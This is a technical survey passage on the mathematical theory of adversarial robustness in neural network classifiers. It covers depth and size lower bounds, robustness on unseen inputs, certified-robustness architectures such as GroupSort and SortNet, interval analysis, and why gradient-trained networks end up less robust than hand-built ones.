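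With δ = 1 and ρ = 1/2, scaling the problem to a unit ball and slope 1 requires an accuracy of about 1/12, so the polynomial's degree in d is of order 12⁹, or about five billion. Ignoring constants, the polynomial bound is smaller than the bound for fixed dimensions only when d exceeds 50 billion. The theorem rules out a proof that depth 2 needs exponential width here as d grows, but the known depth-3 networks are far smaller at any realistic size.

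It also covers only a single bump. If we add N approximate bumps, their errors can add up, so each must be accurate to about 1/N, which makes the width exponential in N⁹. For well-spread inputs on a sphere, approximating bumps is unnecessary because the depth-2 network with one neuron per example is already robust. For arbitrary data, the known robust networks process the examples one after another in many layers, but these constructions don't prove that depth is necessary.

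The lower bounds for oscillating functions have little bearing on robustness at ordinary radii. An error of 1/d³ matters to the argument above only if 1 − ρ is about that small, which in 1,000 dimensions means a robustness ratio of about 0.999999999. Even then, a classifier only needs the correct sign on the balls and can take any value between them, so it does not have to approximate the distance function closely.

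*Depth Separations in Neural Networks: Separating the Dimension from the Accuracy* (2024) proves a separation at constant accuracy for functions of constant slope. On the unit cube, depth-2 networks with at most exponentially large weights need width exponential in d to approximate certain functions that small depth-3 networks can represent. This does not fully settle the 2019 question, which concerns a region of fixed radius, because the cube has a diameter of √d. Shrinking the cube to fit into such a region increases the slope to order √d.

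This result makes it more plausible that some smooth classifiers need a second hidden layer. But it bounds the size needed to approximate the function at all, not the extra size needed for robustness. None of these separations proves that robustness itself needs depth. That would require data that a small depth-2 network can fit and a small depth-3 network can fit robustly, but that no small depth-2 network can fit robustly.

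Any such proof for greater depths faces an obstacle. Gal Vardi, Daniel Reichman, Toniann Pitassi and Ohad Shamir (2021), in *Size and depth separation in approximating benign functions with neural networks*, call a function benign if a computer can evaluate it efficiently and its Lipschitz constant is at most polynomial in d. They showed that finding a benign function that polynomial-size networks of depth 4 cannot approximate would solve long-standing open problems in computational complexity. Such networks can simulate shallow circuits of threshold gates, so a limit on the networks would also be a limit on the circuits, and nobody knows how to prove limits of that kind. So the lack of a theorem that smooth robust classifiers need five or ten layers is only weak evidence that fewer are enough.

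## The size needed for robustness on unseen inputs

To have low robust test error, a network must be correct on a ball around almost every input the distribution can produce, whereas robust memorization only requires this around the N training examples. Li and colleagues prove that low robust test error can take a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension d, even when a linear rule classifies every unperturbed input correctly.

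### Separated classes have a robust classifier

Let A and B be the sets of all possible positive and negative inputs, including those outside the training set. In this section, δ is the smallest distance between A and B. Yang and colleagues apply the distance function from the first section to A and B, taking the distance from x to B minus the distance from x to A, divided by δ. Its sign is correct at every point less than δ/2 from a possible input, so the robust test error is zero for every ρ below 1. With more than two classes, the classifier chooses the class nearest to x.

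Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy need not conflict. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that a trade-off may be inevitable, because they found a distribution for which every accurate classifier is vulnerable. But the two classes in that example overlap, and the result requires perturbations at least as large as the distance between the class means. Image classes seem to be farther apart. In CIFAR-10, test images are also at least 0.220 from training images of other classes in the ℓ∞ norm. Yang and colleagues note that the full classes could still contain closer pairs that are too rare to appear in the test set.

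Trained networks do much worse than this function on new images. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using adversarial training, which uses perturbed inputs. The network withstood their attack on about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. Adding dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) to their most robust method narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 43 to 26 percentage points, but test accuracy under attack only rose from 49% to 52%. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to current training methods.

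### From a function to a network

Li and colleagues reply that the existence of a robust function does not establish how large a network must be to compute it. They show that about ((1 − ρ)δ/2)^(−d) parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to approximate a version of the distance function as closely as robustness requires. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, that is 40^d, or about 4 × 10³³ parameters in 21 dimensions.

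Exponentially many parameters can also be necessary, but the simplest proof of this applies even without robustness. If the points of a grid with spacing δ in the unit cube are labeled arbitrarily, the two classes are at least δ apart, and networks that can fit every labeling need about δ^(−d/2) parameters, even with r = 0. This example doesn't explain why robustness in particular is difficult, because networks of ordinary size classify unperturbed images well in practice. Li and colleagues therefore looked for classes that are easy to tell apart when robustness is not required.

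### A pattern hidden beside a hyperplane

Let K be 1/δ, rounded down. Place a grid of K^(d−1) points on the hyperplane where the last coordinate is 1/2, with each of the other d − 1 coordinates taking the values 1/K, 2/K, …, 1. Label each grid point +1 or −1, in any pattern. To get the inputs, shift each point off the hyperplane by the attack radius r, upwards if its label is +1 and downwards if it is −1.

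A linear rule that checks whether the last coordinate exceeds 1/2 classifies all the inputs correctly. Li and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can learn a linear rule with error at most β from order d/β² examples. The classes are well separated because two inputs with different labels come from different grid points, so they differ by at least 1/K ≥ δ in one of the first d − 1 coordinates.

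An attacker can move every input back to its grid point by changing the last coordinate by r. A robust network must still give the correct label there. Since the last coordinate is 1/2 at every grid point, the network has to reproduce the whole pattern on the grid from the other coordinates.

Suppose that for every pattern, some network with at most P parameters does this. These networks can then label K^(d−1) points in every possible way. They may have different architectures, so Li and colleagues embed them all in a single large network with about P layers of P neurons each. It has about P³ parameters, so its VC dimension is at most of order (P³)² = P⁶. This has to be at least K^(d−1), which gives

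P = Ω(δ^(−(d−1)/6)).

For any smaller P, at least one pattern has no robust network of that size. The bound holds whether or not P counts the zero weights. The same argument gives an exponential bound for any family of models whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters, including networks with sigmoid activations.

The proof does not identify a hard pattern, and some complicated-looking patterns are easy. In a checkerboard pattern, for example, neighbouring grid points have opposite labels. A deep network can round each of the first d − 1 coordinates to the grid, add up their positions and check whether the sum is even. This takes few parameters because the pattern follows a short rule, which most patterns do not.

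### When the network may make errors

A classifier can be useful even if it has a small robust test error, so the bound should also hold for networks that make some errors. If each network may fail on a tenth of the inputs, networks for different label patterns can fail on different inputs, so there may be no fixed set of points that the networks label in every possible way.

Li and colleagues solve this by counting. Write n for K^(d−1) and choose n/2 grid points at random. For a given pattern, each point drawn avoids the errors with probability at least (0.9n − 0.5n)/(0.5n) = 0.8, whatever the earlier draws were, so the whole subset avoids them with probability at least 0.8^(n/2). Some particular subset must therefore be free of errors for at least this share of the 2^n patterns. Each labelling of that subset belongs to 2^(n/2) patterns, so the networks correctly produce at least

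2^n · 0.8^(n/2) / 2^(n/2) = 1.6^(n/2)

different labellings of it.

A class of classifiers with VC dimension D can label n/2 points in at most (en/(2D))^D ways, provided D is at most n/2. This bound reaches 1.6^(n/2) only if D is at least n/20. Allowing 10% errors thus lowers the required VC dimension by a factor of 20, so the exponential growth remains.

This result covers inputs drawn uniformly from the n shifted points. Li and colleagues extend it to distributions that give every set of inputs at least μ times its uniform probability, for some μ > 0. A smaller network then has a robust test error of at least a constant times μ. Some such condition is necessary, because if the distribution were concentrated on a few inputs, a network could have low error without fitting the rest of the pattern.

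### Why the classes depend on the radius

The theorem holds for every robustness ratio ρ between 0 and 1, but the classes it uses depend on ρ. The shift must be at most r, because if the inputs were farther than r from the hyperplane, the attacker could not move them across it and the linear rule would be robust.

For fixed classes with a shift of h, the number of parameters needed jumps when the radius reaches h. Below h, a linear function with d + 1 parameters is robust. From h up to just below δ/2, a network has to encode the pattern. So the theorem does not prove that any single pair of classes is hard at every radius, however small.

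It is also consistent with the finding that robustly memorizing a finite dataset at very small radii requires almost no increase in network size. That finding compares worst cases, and in the worst case even a non-robust network has to store arbitrary labels. In the grid example, a non-robust classifier can avoid storing them by using the last coordinate.

### The size of the bound

With δ = 0.1, each of the first d − 1 coordinates has ten possible values. Ignoring constants, the bound by Li and colleagues gives about 2,000 parameters for d = 21 and about 10¹³⁰ for d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

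The figure of 2,000 is very low for a pattern of 10²⁰ labels. The exponent is small because the proof embeds all the networks in a single network with P³ parameters. Counting architectures instead gives a larger exponent. When P exceeds d, there are at most about (2P)^(2P) ways to connect a network with P non-zero weights. Each architecture has a VC dimension of at most order P², and combining all of them hardly raises this bound. P² must therefore be at least of order K^(d−1), so the exponent becomes (d − 1)/2.

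| | d = 21 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 10²⁰ | 10⁷⁸³ |
| Bound by Li and colleagues | 2,000 | 10¹³⁰ |
| Bound from counting architectures | 10¹⁰ | 10³⁹¹ |

The larger bound is close to the best possible for this example. A network can number the grid points as in the construction for very small radii, then look up their labels as in plain memorization. This works for every ρ below 1 and takes about K^((d−1)/2) parameters, up to factors polynomial in d, but it requires very long weights. With 32-bit weights, storing 10²⁰ arbitrary labels takes on the order of 10¹⁸ parameters.

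### Data on a low-dimensional manifold

Images fill only a small part of the space of all pixel values. Li and colleagues cite a study that compressed the 784 pixels of MNIST images to about 10 numbers. They therefore consider inputs on a manifold, a smooth curved surface, whose dimension q is much smaller than d. In the ℓ∞ norm, they prove that a ReLU network with

Õ(((1 − ρ)δ/(2√d))^(−s)) parameters, where s = O(q log d),

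has zero robust test error.

The construction covers the manifold with small patches. On each patch, a linear projection onto s dimensions scales all distances by roughly the same factor. The network approximates the distance function in these s dimensions and then blends the results from overlapping patches. The theorem applies to compact manifolds that allow polynomial-like blending functions, and its size bound treats properties such as the manifold's curvature as fixed.

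The improvement is large, but the resulting network is still impractically large. With d = 784, q = 10, δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and the constant in s set to 1, the bound is about 10²⁰³, compared with about 10¹²⁵⁶ without a manifold. Li and colleagues describe their result as exponential in q, which leaves out logarithmic factors of d in the exponent.

The guarantee is also weaker than ordinary robustness because it only covers perturbed inputs that stay on the manifold. An attacker who changes pixels freely will usually produce an input off the manifold, where the guarantee doesn't constrain the network's output.

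Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for manifolds with non-negative Ricci curvature, which include flat ones:

P = Ω((δ√(d/q))^(−q/2)).

The bound is exponential in q only if δ is smaller than √(q/d), which is about 0.11 for d = 784 and q = 10. With these values of d and q, the bound is about 2 parameters at δ = 0.1 and about 180,000 at δ = 0.01.

The proof places many well-spaced points on the manifold and labels them arbitrarily. Plain classification of these points is just as hard, so the theorem does not separate robust from plain classification. The hyperplane construction does separate the two for low-dimensional data. Building it in q dimensions and adding d − q constant coordinates gives a bound of δ^(−(q−1)/6), or δ^(−(q−1)/2) with the better count. For q = 10 and δ = 0.1, these bounds are about 30 and 30,000 parameters. If natural images have such a low dimension and are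 this well separated, the grid argument does not show that they need enormous networks.

### Earlier examples by Nakkiran

The idea of hiding a hard pattern behind an easy but fragile coordinate goes back to Nakkiran's 2019 paper, which also contains an example where robustness requires little extra size. In that example, the label y is +1 or −1, and each coordinate of the input independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. The sign of the sum of the coordinates is a very accurate classifier in high dimensions. With 100,000 coordinates, the sum is typically about 2,000 away from zero. But an attacker who changes each coordinate by up to 1/2 can shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has a test error above some positive constant under this attack.

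Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding removes the attack's effect. A depth-2 ReLU network can do this with two neurons per coordinate, by applying the one-dimensional network from the first section, with slope 2, to each coordinate. So the robust classifier needs a hidden layer, but its size is only of order d, counting only nonzero weights.

Nakkiran's harder example uses a random binary string z and a function g that labels it 0 or 1. The input consists of z and an extra coordinate equal to r·g(z). A plain classifier reads the label from the extra coordinate, but the attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier must compute g(z). If g is a random function, any algorithm that does noticeably better than guessing needs exponential time. A variant of the example spreads the fragile information over many coordinates that are each uniformly distributed, so no single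 coordinate stands out.

Li and colleagues say that earlier hardness results, including Nakkiran's, ignore the separation between classes. This is true of the example with noisy coordinates, whose classes overlap, but in the simple version of the harder example, two inputs with different labels must have different strings and are therefore at least 1 apart. Li and colleagues add a bound on the number of parameters of ReLU networks, for any separation δ, and a proof that allows a constant fraction of errors.

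### Natural images and arbitrary patterns

Both lower bounds rely on unstructured patterns. Nakkiran acknowledges that a distribution with such patterns is unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests that g only needs to be hard for the classifiers in use, such as neural networks of a certain size. Nobody has shown that natural images contain patterns that meet even this weaker requirement.

People classify images accurately, and small perturbations rarely mislead them, as Nakkiran and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) both point out. A brain has far fewer than 10¹³⁰ connections, so a requirement of that size cannot be what makes robust image classification hard for networks.

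Real images have a counterpart to the fragile coordinate. Prach and Lampert found directions in the input space along which images vary very little. A robust classifier cannot use these directions because a small perturbation can overwrite them. Yet networks given only the components of CIFAR-10 images along these directions reach high accuracy on unperturbed images. So ordinary training can use weak features, as in the grid example. This does not show that the stronger features form an arbitrary pattern.

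### Too few parameters or too little data

Li and colleagues conjecture that trained networks have low robust test accuracy because of limited expressive power, not because of training algorithms. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe how a network of limited size could produce the results seen in practice. They start with a network with polynomially many parameters that classifies unperturbed inputs well but is not robust. They then add about Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to override its output inside the balls around the N training examples. The combined network is robust on the training set and accurate on fresh inputs, but it is still vulnerable to perturbations of those fresh inputs.

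For CIFAR-10, Nd is about 150 million. Li and Li contrast this with an exponential lower bound on the size of networks that are robust on unseen inputs. They state the bound for classes that a polynomial-size network can classify if it need not be robust. The linearly separable grid already has this property, so the bound is again about the worst case.

Prach and Lampert use almost the same construction to show that the amount of data can limit robustness. The first d − 1 coordinates are +1 or −1, an arbitrary function of them determines the label, and the last coordinate reveals the label but is tiny. With N = 50,000 examples, they take d = 23, which gives about 4.2 million combinations of the first 22 coordinates. The training set contains at most 1.2% of them. After an attacker erases the last coordinate, even an arbitrarily large network can only guess the labels of the combinations missing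 from the training set. Averaged over all patterns, its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

This can be reconciled with a result by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, which Nakkiran summarizes as showing that polynomially many examples are often enough to learn a robust classifier if one exists. When a learner chooses from a finite list of classifiers that includes a robust one, the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length. There are at most 2^(32P) networks of a given architecture with P 32-bit parameters, so on the order of P examples are enough if one of them is robust, although finding that network may take too much computation. A family of tasks can therefore require exponentially many examples only if its robust networks are exponentially large.

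Because of this link, the grid example cannot show which shortage matters for real images, but Prach and Lampert's experiments are more informative. More training data reliably increased robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they conclude that the amount of data is the main factor. If the networks had been too small to represent a more robust classifier, extra data should not have helped much.

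They also report that their robust architectures can fit the training data robustly. This is weaker evidence that the networks are large enough, because Li and colleagues proved that a network can be large enough to fit the training set robustly and still be far too small to be robust on the whole distribution.

### Networks trained on unperturbed data

A network can also lack robustness because its training objective does not require it. In *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) study depth-2 networks that have all weights and biases between −1 and 1 and minimize cross-entropy loss on unperturbed examples.

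Their theorem compares how well networks of some width k₀ can fit the data before and after perturbation. Some network of this width must satisfy yf(x) ≥ c₀ on all training examples. Then add a copy of each example, perturbed by at most r, and suppose that no network of width k₀ achieves an average yf(x) above c₁ on the enlarged set. For ReLU networks of any width k > k₀ that minimize the loss on the original N examples, the robust accuracy on fresh inputs is, with probability 1 − O(η), at most

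1 − Ω( (c₀ − 2c₁)/(dk₀) − (c₁/(dk₀))·(k₀/k + 1/k₀) − √(log(d/η)/N) ).

The bound is informative when perturbation makes the data much harder to fit, so that c₁ is much smaller than c₀. Yu and colleagues cite the grid pattern as a case where even a small perturbation radius does this. In such cases, minimizing the loss favours the feature that is easy to fit, even if it is fragile.

The range of robust accuracies that the theorem rules out depends on c₀. With weights of at most 1, c₀ can be as large as order dk₀, and the loss in robust accuracy can then be a constant. If c₀ = 1, c₁ = 0, d = 784 and k₀ = 100, however, the first term is 1/78,400, ignoring constants, so even with unlimited data the theorem rules out only robust accuracies above about 99.999%. With these values, it rules out nothing until N exceeds roughly 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹.

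Unlike the grid bound, this limit holds for every width above k₀, however large. It holds even at widths where a robust network exists, because minimizing the loss on unperturbed examples does not favor that network.

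## Architectures whose robustness can be certified

A network can be robust without anyone being able to prove it in practice. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every network. Faster methods compute a certified radius, which is never larger than the true robust radius but can be much smaller. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) puts the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 60%, far below ordinary networks' accuracy on unchanged images. How much a method can certify depends on the architecture and the weights, and can differ greatly even between two networks that classify every input identically.

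### Multiplying the norms of the layers

Dividing the margin by any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius. The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' norms, since the ReLU has slope at most 1. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. In the ℓ∞ norm, this factor is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron.

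The product of the layers' norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant even for a tiny network. The function |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x) has slope ±1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its two layers have norms 1 and 2, whose product is 2. Suppose the training examples −2, 0 and 2 have labels +1, −1 and +1. The network f(x) = |x| − 1 has margin 1 at each example and keeps the correct sign under every change shorter than 1. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius at all three examples, because neighboring examples have opposite labels and are 2 apart. Dividing the margin by the product of the norms certifies a radius of only 1/2.

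Huster and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network of any depth expresses |x|, the product of its layers' ℓ∞ norms is at least 2. They follow the network's slope along a line and add the sizes of all its changes to the absolute slopes at the two ends. For the input x, this total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A ReLU cannot increase the total. For example, where it cuts off a dip, the slope rises from negative to zero and then to positive, which adds up to no more than before. Each layer multiplies the total by at most its norm, so if the product of the norms is K, the network's total is at most 2K. The total for |x| is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so K is at least 2.

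The same theorem implies a smaller certified radius for functions with more turns. Take N examples on a line, 2 apart, with alternating labels, and a network with margin at least m at each. Its output changes by at least 2m between neighbours, so its slope must reach m in one gap, −m in the next, and so on. The total is then at least 2m(N − 1), which makes K at least m(N − 1). The certified radius m/K is therefore at most 1/(N − 1), or about 0.04 for 25 examples, although robustness is possible at any radius below 1 on these data.

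These limits do not exclude any classifier. If we divide each layer's weights by the layer's norm and adjust the biases to match, every layer has norm 1 and the output keeps its sign everywhere. This rescaling does shrink the margin, which reduces the certified radius.

Huster and colleagues use a false inequality to extend their limit to Euclidean norms. The matrix with the single column (1, −1) is a counterexample, since its ℓ∞ norm is 1 and its Euclidean norm is √2. Anil, Lucas and Grosse prove the Euclidean case another way in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2018). They show that if every layer has norm at most 1 and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear, so it cannot be |x|.

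The gradient is a product of weight matrices with the neurons' slopes, 0 or 1, in between. None of these factors can lengthen a vector, so for the gradient to have length 1, none may shorten it either. An inactive neuron in the last hidden layer sets its entry in the last layer's weight vector to zero, which shortens that vector unless the entry was already zero. All neurons with a non-zero weight there must therefore be active almost everywhere, which makes the last hidden layer linear. The last two layers then merge into one, and the same argument removes the other ReLUs in turn. The argument works for every non-decreasing activation with slope at most 1.

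For depth-2 networks, Huster and colleagues discuss a more careful bound that considers both layers together and takes the steepest slope over all combinations of active and inactive neurons. For |x| this gives the correct value of 1. But the method also includes combinations that no input produces. For σ(x − 1) − σ(−x − 1), whose slope is at most 1, it returns 2 because it allows both neurons to be active at once.

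### Sorting instead of the ReLU

Anil and colleagues replace the ReLU with an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. The version with groups of two, called MaxMin, lets a network compute |x| by forming x and −x, sorting them and keeping the larger. Both linear layers have ℓ∞ norm 1, so the certificate is exact.

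Anil and colleagues prove that MaxMin networks can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 on a bounded region, even though the product of their norms never exceeds 1. A linear function can match any two values at two points, as long as the values satisfy the Lipschitz bound. If two networks compute f and g, a larger network can run them side by side, sort their outputs and keep the maximum or the minimum. Repeatedly taking maxima and minima in this way approximates any function that satisfies the bound arbitrarily closely.

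The proof limits the ℓ∞ norm of every layer after the first, because placing two networks side by side can increase a layer's Euclidean norm. Anil and colleagues left open whether networks with Euclidean limits on all layers can also approximate every such function. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) contains a related theorem for a class of residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. Networks in this class, which is related to GroupSort, all have Lipschitz constant at most 1, and a width of d + 3 is enough for them to approximate every function with that property.

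A ReLU network of similar size can compute the same function as any MaxMin network, because max(a, b) = b + σ(a − b). However, the product of the ReLU network's norms is larger.

Anil and colleagues trained networks with Euclidean limits to reproduce a 512-dimensional cone of slope 1, and scored them on a scale where the exact cone gets 1. At depth 3, the ReLU network scored 0.46, the MaxMin network 0.72 and a network that sorts whole layers 1.00. At depth 7, the ReLU network's score rose to 0.49 and the MaxMin network's to 0.88.

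### The maximum norm

The difficulty is greater when an attacker may change every coordinate by up to r. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) considers networks whose layers have ℓ∞ norm at most 1 and whose activations act on each neuron separately and can be any function with slope at most 1. On some very simple datasets, the margin of these networks certifies a radius of at most 1/(2d).

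One such dataset has a negative example at the origin and a positive example at each of the d unit vectors, so the label is the logical OR of the coordinates. Any two examples are 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Robust classification is therefore possible at any radius below 1/2, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with Lipschitz constant 1 certifies every such radius.

The proof bounds the sum of the absolute changes in a neuron's value when the input moves from the origin to each of the d unit vectors. In the first layer, this sum is at most the sum of the neuron's absolute weights, which is at most 1. A neuron in the next layer combines such values with weights whose absolute values also add up to at most 1, so its sum is at most 1 as well. The same holds for every later layer, including the output. For at least one unit vector, the output therefore changes by at most 1/d. The output has to change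 sign between the origin and that unit vector, so its margin at one of these two examples is at most 1/(2d).

With 784 coordinates, the limit is about 0.0006. The linear rule (x₁ + … + x_d − 1/2)/d already reaches it, so the hidden layers do not improve the certificate on this dataset. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on the number of ones in the input, such as AND, parity and majority.

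This result shows that activations that shrink the gradient, which Anil and colleagues blamed for the problem, do not fully explain it. The absolute value does not shrink the gradient, and with Euclidean limits, networks that use it as their activation can express the same functions as MaxMin networks. In the ℓ∞ norm, however, it fails like every other activation that acts on single neurons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these networks fail because they cannot compute order statistics, such as the maximum, the second-largest coordinate or the median. On the d-dimensional unit cube, the networks they consider approximate the largest coordinate with an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some point, while the constant 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2 everywhere.

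MaxMin networks can compute these functions, but they compare only two numbers at a time. A MaxMin network with at most log₂ d layers, rounded down, has an error of at least 1/4 on some input when it approximates the largest coordinate. In 784 dimensions this applies to networks of up to nine layers, and Zhang and colleagues report that earlier work used at most four. Depth of order log d is enough for order statistics, but some Boolean functions need depth of order d.

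Another design uses neurons that output the ℓ∞ distance from their input to a stored vector, plus a constant. If the stored vector is (−1, …, −1) and the constant is −1, the neuron outputs the largest coordinate of any point in the unit cube. Two layers of such neurons can represent every Boolean function, although the width may have to be exponential in d. For some functions, including the median, more layers can avoid this exponential width.

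Zhang and colleagues combined both ideas in SortNet, whose neurons take weighted sums of their sorted inputs. On MNIST at radius 0.3, SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 93.4%, while a GroupSort network's was trivial. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, SortNet reached 40.4%.

### Passing a box through the network

Interval analysis certifies ordinary ReLU networks without a Lipschitz constant. It starts with a box of inputs and computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. The bounds of a sum are found by adding the bounds of its terms, multiplying by a negative weight swaps the lower and upper bounds, and the ReLU applies to each bound separately. If the lower bound of the output is positive, the network outputs a positive number on the whole box.

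The computed range always contains the true one, but it can be wider. For |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x) on the interval from −1 to 1, each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so the computed range of the sum is 0 to 2, while the true range is 0 to 1. The computed range is wider because the method treats the neurons as independent, although no x makes both of them equal to 1.

How much precision this costs depends on the weights. For the examples −2, 0 and 2, consider the networks

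f(x) = (σ(x − t) + σ(−x − t))/(1 − t) − 1, with 0 ≤ t < 1.

All of these networks are negative between −1 and 1 and positive outside, so they classify every input identically. On the interval from −a to a, with a > t, interval analysis computes an upper limit of 2(a − t)/(1 − t) − 1, which is negative only if a < (1 + t)/2. It therefore proves robustness up to 0.5 when t = 0 and up to 0.95 when t = 0.9. The product of the norms instead certifies less for the larger t, 0.5 when t = 0 but only 0.05 when t = 0.9, because the network with t = 0.9 is ten times as steep.

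Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every error η > 0, there is a ReLU network for which interval analysis computes the function's range on every box in the region to within η at either end. If we apply this result to the distance function for separated data, measured in the ℓ∞ norm, any η below 1 − ρ gives a network that interval analysis can prove robust at ratio ρ.

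The construction cuts the function into horizontal slices of height η/2 and builds a subnetwork for each slice. The subnetwork adds up bumps that equal 1 on boxes where the function lies above the slice, then clips the sum at 1. If the function is well above the slice on the whole input box, one bump equals 1 on that box and the computed range of the clipped sum is exactly 1, and if the function is well below the slice, all the bumps are 0. Clipping keeps the errors of the bumps from accumulating, so only the few slices near the function's minimum and maximum on the box cause error in the computed range.

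Baader and colleagues do not bound the size of the network, and their construction can be very large. It uses a separate bump for every box of grid cells on which the function is high enough. A grid with ten cells along each axis has 55 intervals per axis, which gives 55ᵈ boxes in d dimensions, or about 10¹³⁶⁴ when d = 784.

### Limits of interval analysis

At depth 2, no such theorem can hold. Mirman and colleagues take examples on a line, 2 apart, with alternating labels, so the radius equals the robustness ratio ρ. They prove that for ⌈2/ρ⌉ + 5 or more examples (⌈2/ρ⌉ is 2/ρ rounded up), interval analysis cannot prove robustness at ratio ρ for any depth-2 ReLU network that fits the labels exactly. With 25 examples, it cannot prove robustness at any ratio of 0.1 or more. A depth-2 network can still be robust at every ratio below 1, even where interval analysis cannot prove it.

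The reason is that each turn of the function requires another change of slope. A neuron that provides this change stays active to one end of the line, where later neurons must cancel its slope. The slopes cancel in the function, but interval analysis adds their absolute values. At one end of the line, this sum grows with the number of examples until the computed range includes both positive and negative values.

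The networks in the positive theorem avoid this limit because they have several hidden layers, which can clip intermediate results. Zi Wang and colleagues later showed that two hidden layers are enough. They also proved that it is NP-hard to convert an arbitrary network into a form that interval analysis can handle.

A second theorem by Mirman and colleagues shows that, even for three points on a line, no single ReLU network of any depth or shape lets interval analysis prove robustness at every ratio below 1. The formula with t illustrates how this is consistent with the positive theorem. For any given ratio below 1, a t close enough to 1 works, but each fixed t fails at ratios of (1 + t)/2 and above.

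Mirman and colleagues think their results explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for this, because it only rules out proofs that cover all ratios up to 1 at once. The usual attack radius on CIFAR-10 is well below the largest conceivable one, and the positive theorem guarantees that a provable network exists for the training data at that radius. However, that network might be far too large to build, or training might not find it.

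### Tighter relaxations

Interval analysis is the simplest of the convex relaxations, which replace the set of values a network can produce with a larger convex set that is easier to compute. A tighter relaxation also tracks how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, σ(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and σ(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds sum to 1, so the computed range of |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x) is now exact.

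With several inputs, this is not always enough. Write the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1 as x₂ + σ(x₁ − x₂). The corresponding upper limit is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is 3/2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the true maximum is 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that tighter relaxations make more functions of one variable precisely analysable, and can allow exponentially more networks that express the same function. But it also shows that even the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately cannot give exact ranges for convex, increasing, piecewise-linear functions of several variables in general, whichever ReLU network expresses them.

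This impossibility concerns exact ranges, but a proof of robustness at a ratio below 1 can tolerate a small error. The 2019 theorem also applies to relaxations more precise than interval analysis, so they too can certify some ReLU network for any separated dataset at any ratio below 1.

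## Why trained and random networks fall short of the robust ones

The robust networks described so far have weights chosen by hand. For some datasets, training provably produces a much less robust network. We can attribute this to training only if the data permit robustness and the architecture can express a robust network. Vardi and colleagues establish both with an existence theorem, using the depth-2 network with one neuron per training example.

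### One perturbation that defeats every example

Take N inputs of norm √d with labels +1 and −1. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, and let c now stand for the smaller class's share of the examples. Their theorem about training requires

N ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

Train a depth-2 ReLU network of any width on these examples by gradient flow, with the exponential or the logistic loss, and suppose that it reaches zero loss. Scale the network it converges to so that its smallest margin on the training examples is 1. Then there is a vector

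z = η(y₁x₁ + … + y_Nx_N), with η > 0 and length O(√(d/(c²N))),

such that f(xᵢ − z) ≤ −1 for every positive example and f(xᵢ + z) ≥ 1 for every negative one.

The perturbation z is the same for all the examples, apart from its sign. It depends only on the dataset, so it also fools every other depth-2 network that gradient flow could reach from a different starting point or at a different width. Experimenters had observed both single perturbations that fool a network on many images and perturbations that carry over from one network to another.

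For the 3,000 orthogonal inputs in 10,000 dimensions with balanced labels, p is 0 and the condition allows up to 3,333 examples. The scale √(d/(c²N)) is about 3.7. The proof's general constant, 18√2, multiplies this to give a length of 93. That exceeds 70.7, the maximum radius for any network here, so the general bound is uninformative for this dataset. Inserting the dataset's own numbers into the earlier steps of the proof gives a length of 8.9. A length of about 4.7 is enough to bring the output down to 0. The network with one neuron per example has a guaranteed radius of 25 and a true radius of 50.

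### The margin problem

The proof uses a general result about where training ends, rather than following the path of training. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved this result in 2019, and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky strengthened it in 2020.

The exponential loss adds up exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) over the examples. Once every label is correct, making the weights longer always reduces the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction converges, however. Multiplying all parameters of a depth-2 network (without the constant c of the first section) by a positive number a multiplies its output by a², so the direction alone determines every predicted class and hence the robustness. Let θ be the list of all the weights and biases. The limiting direction belongs to a stationary point of the problem

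minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the margin problem in parameter space. A stationary point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the usual first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, but it may not even be a local optimum.

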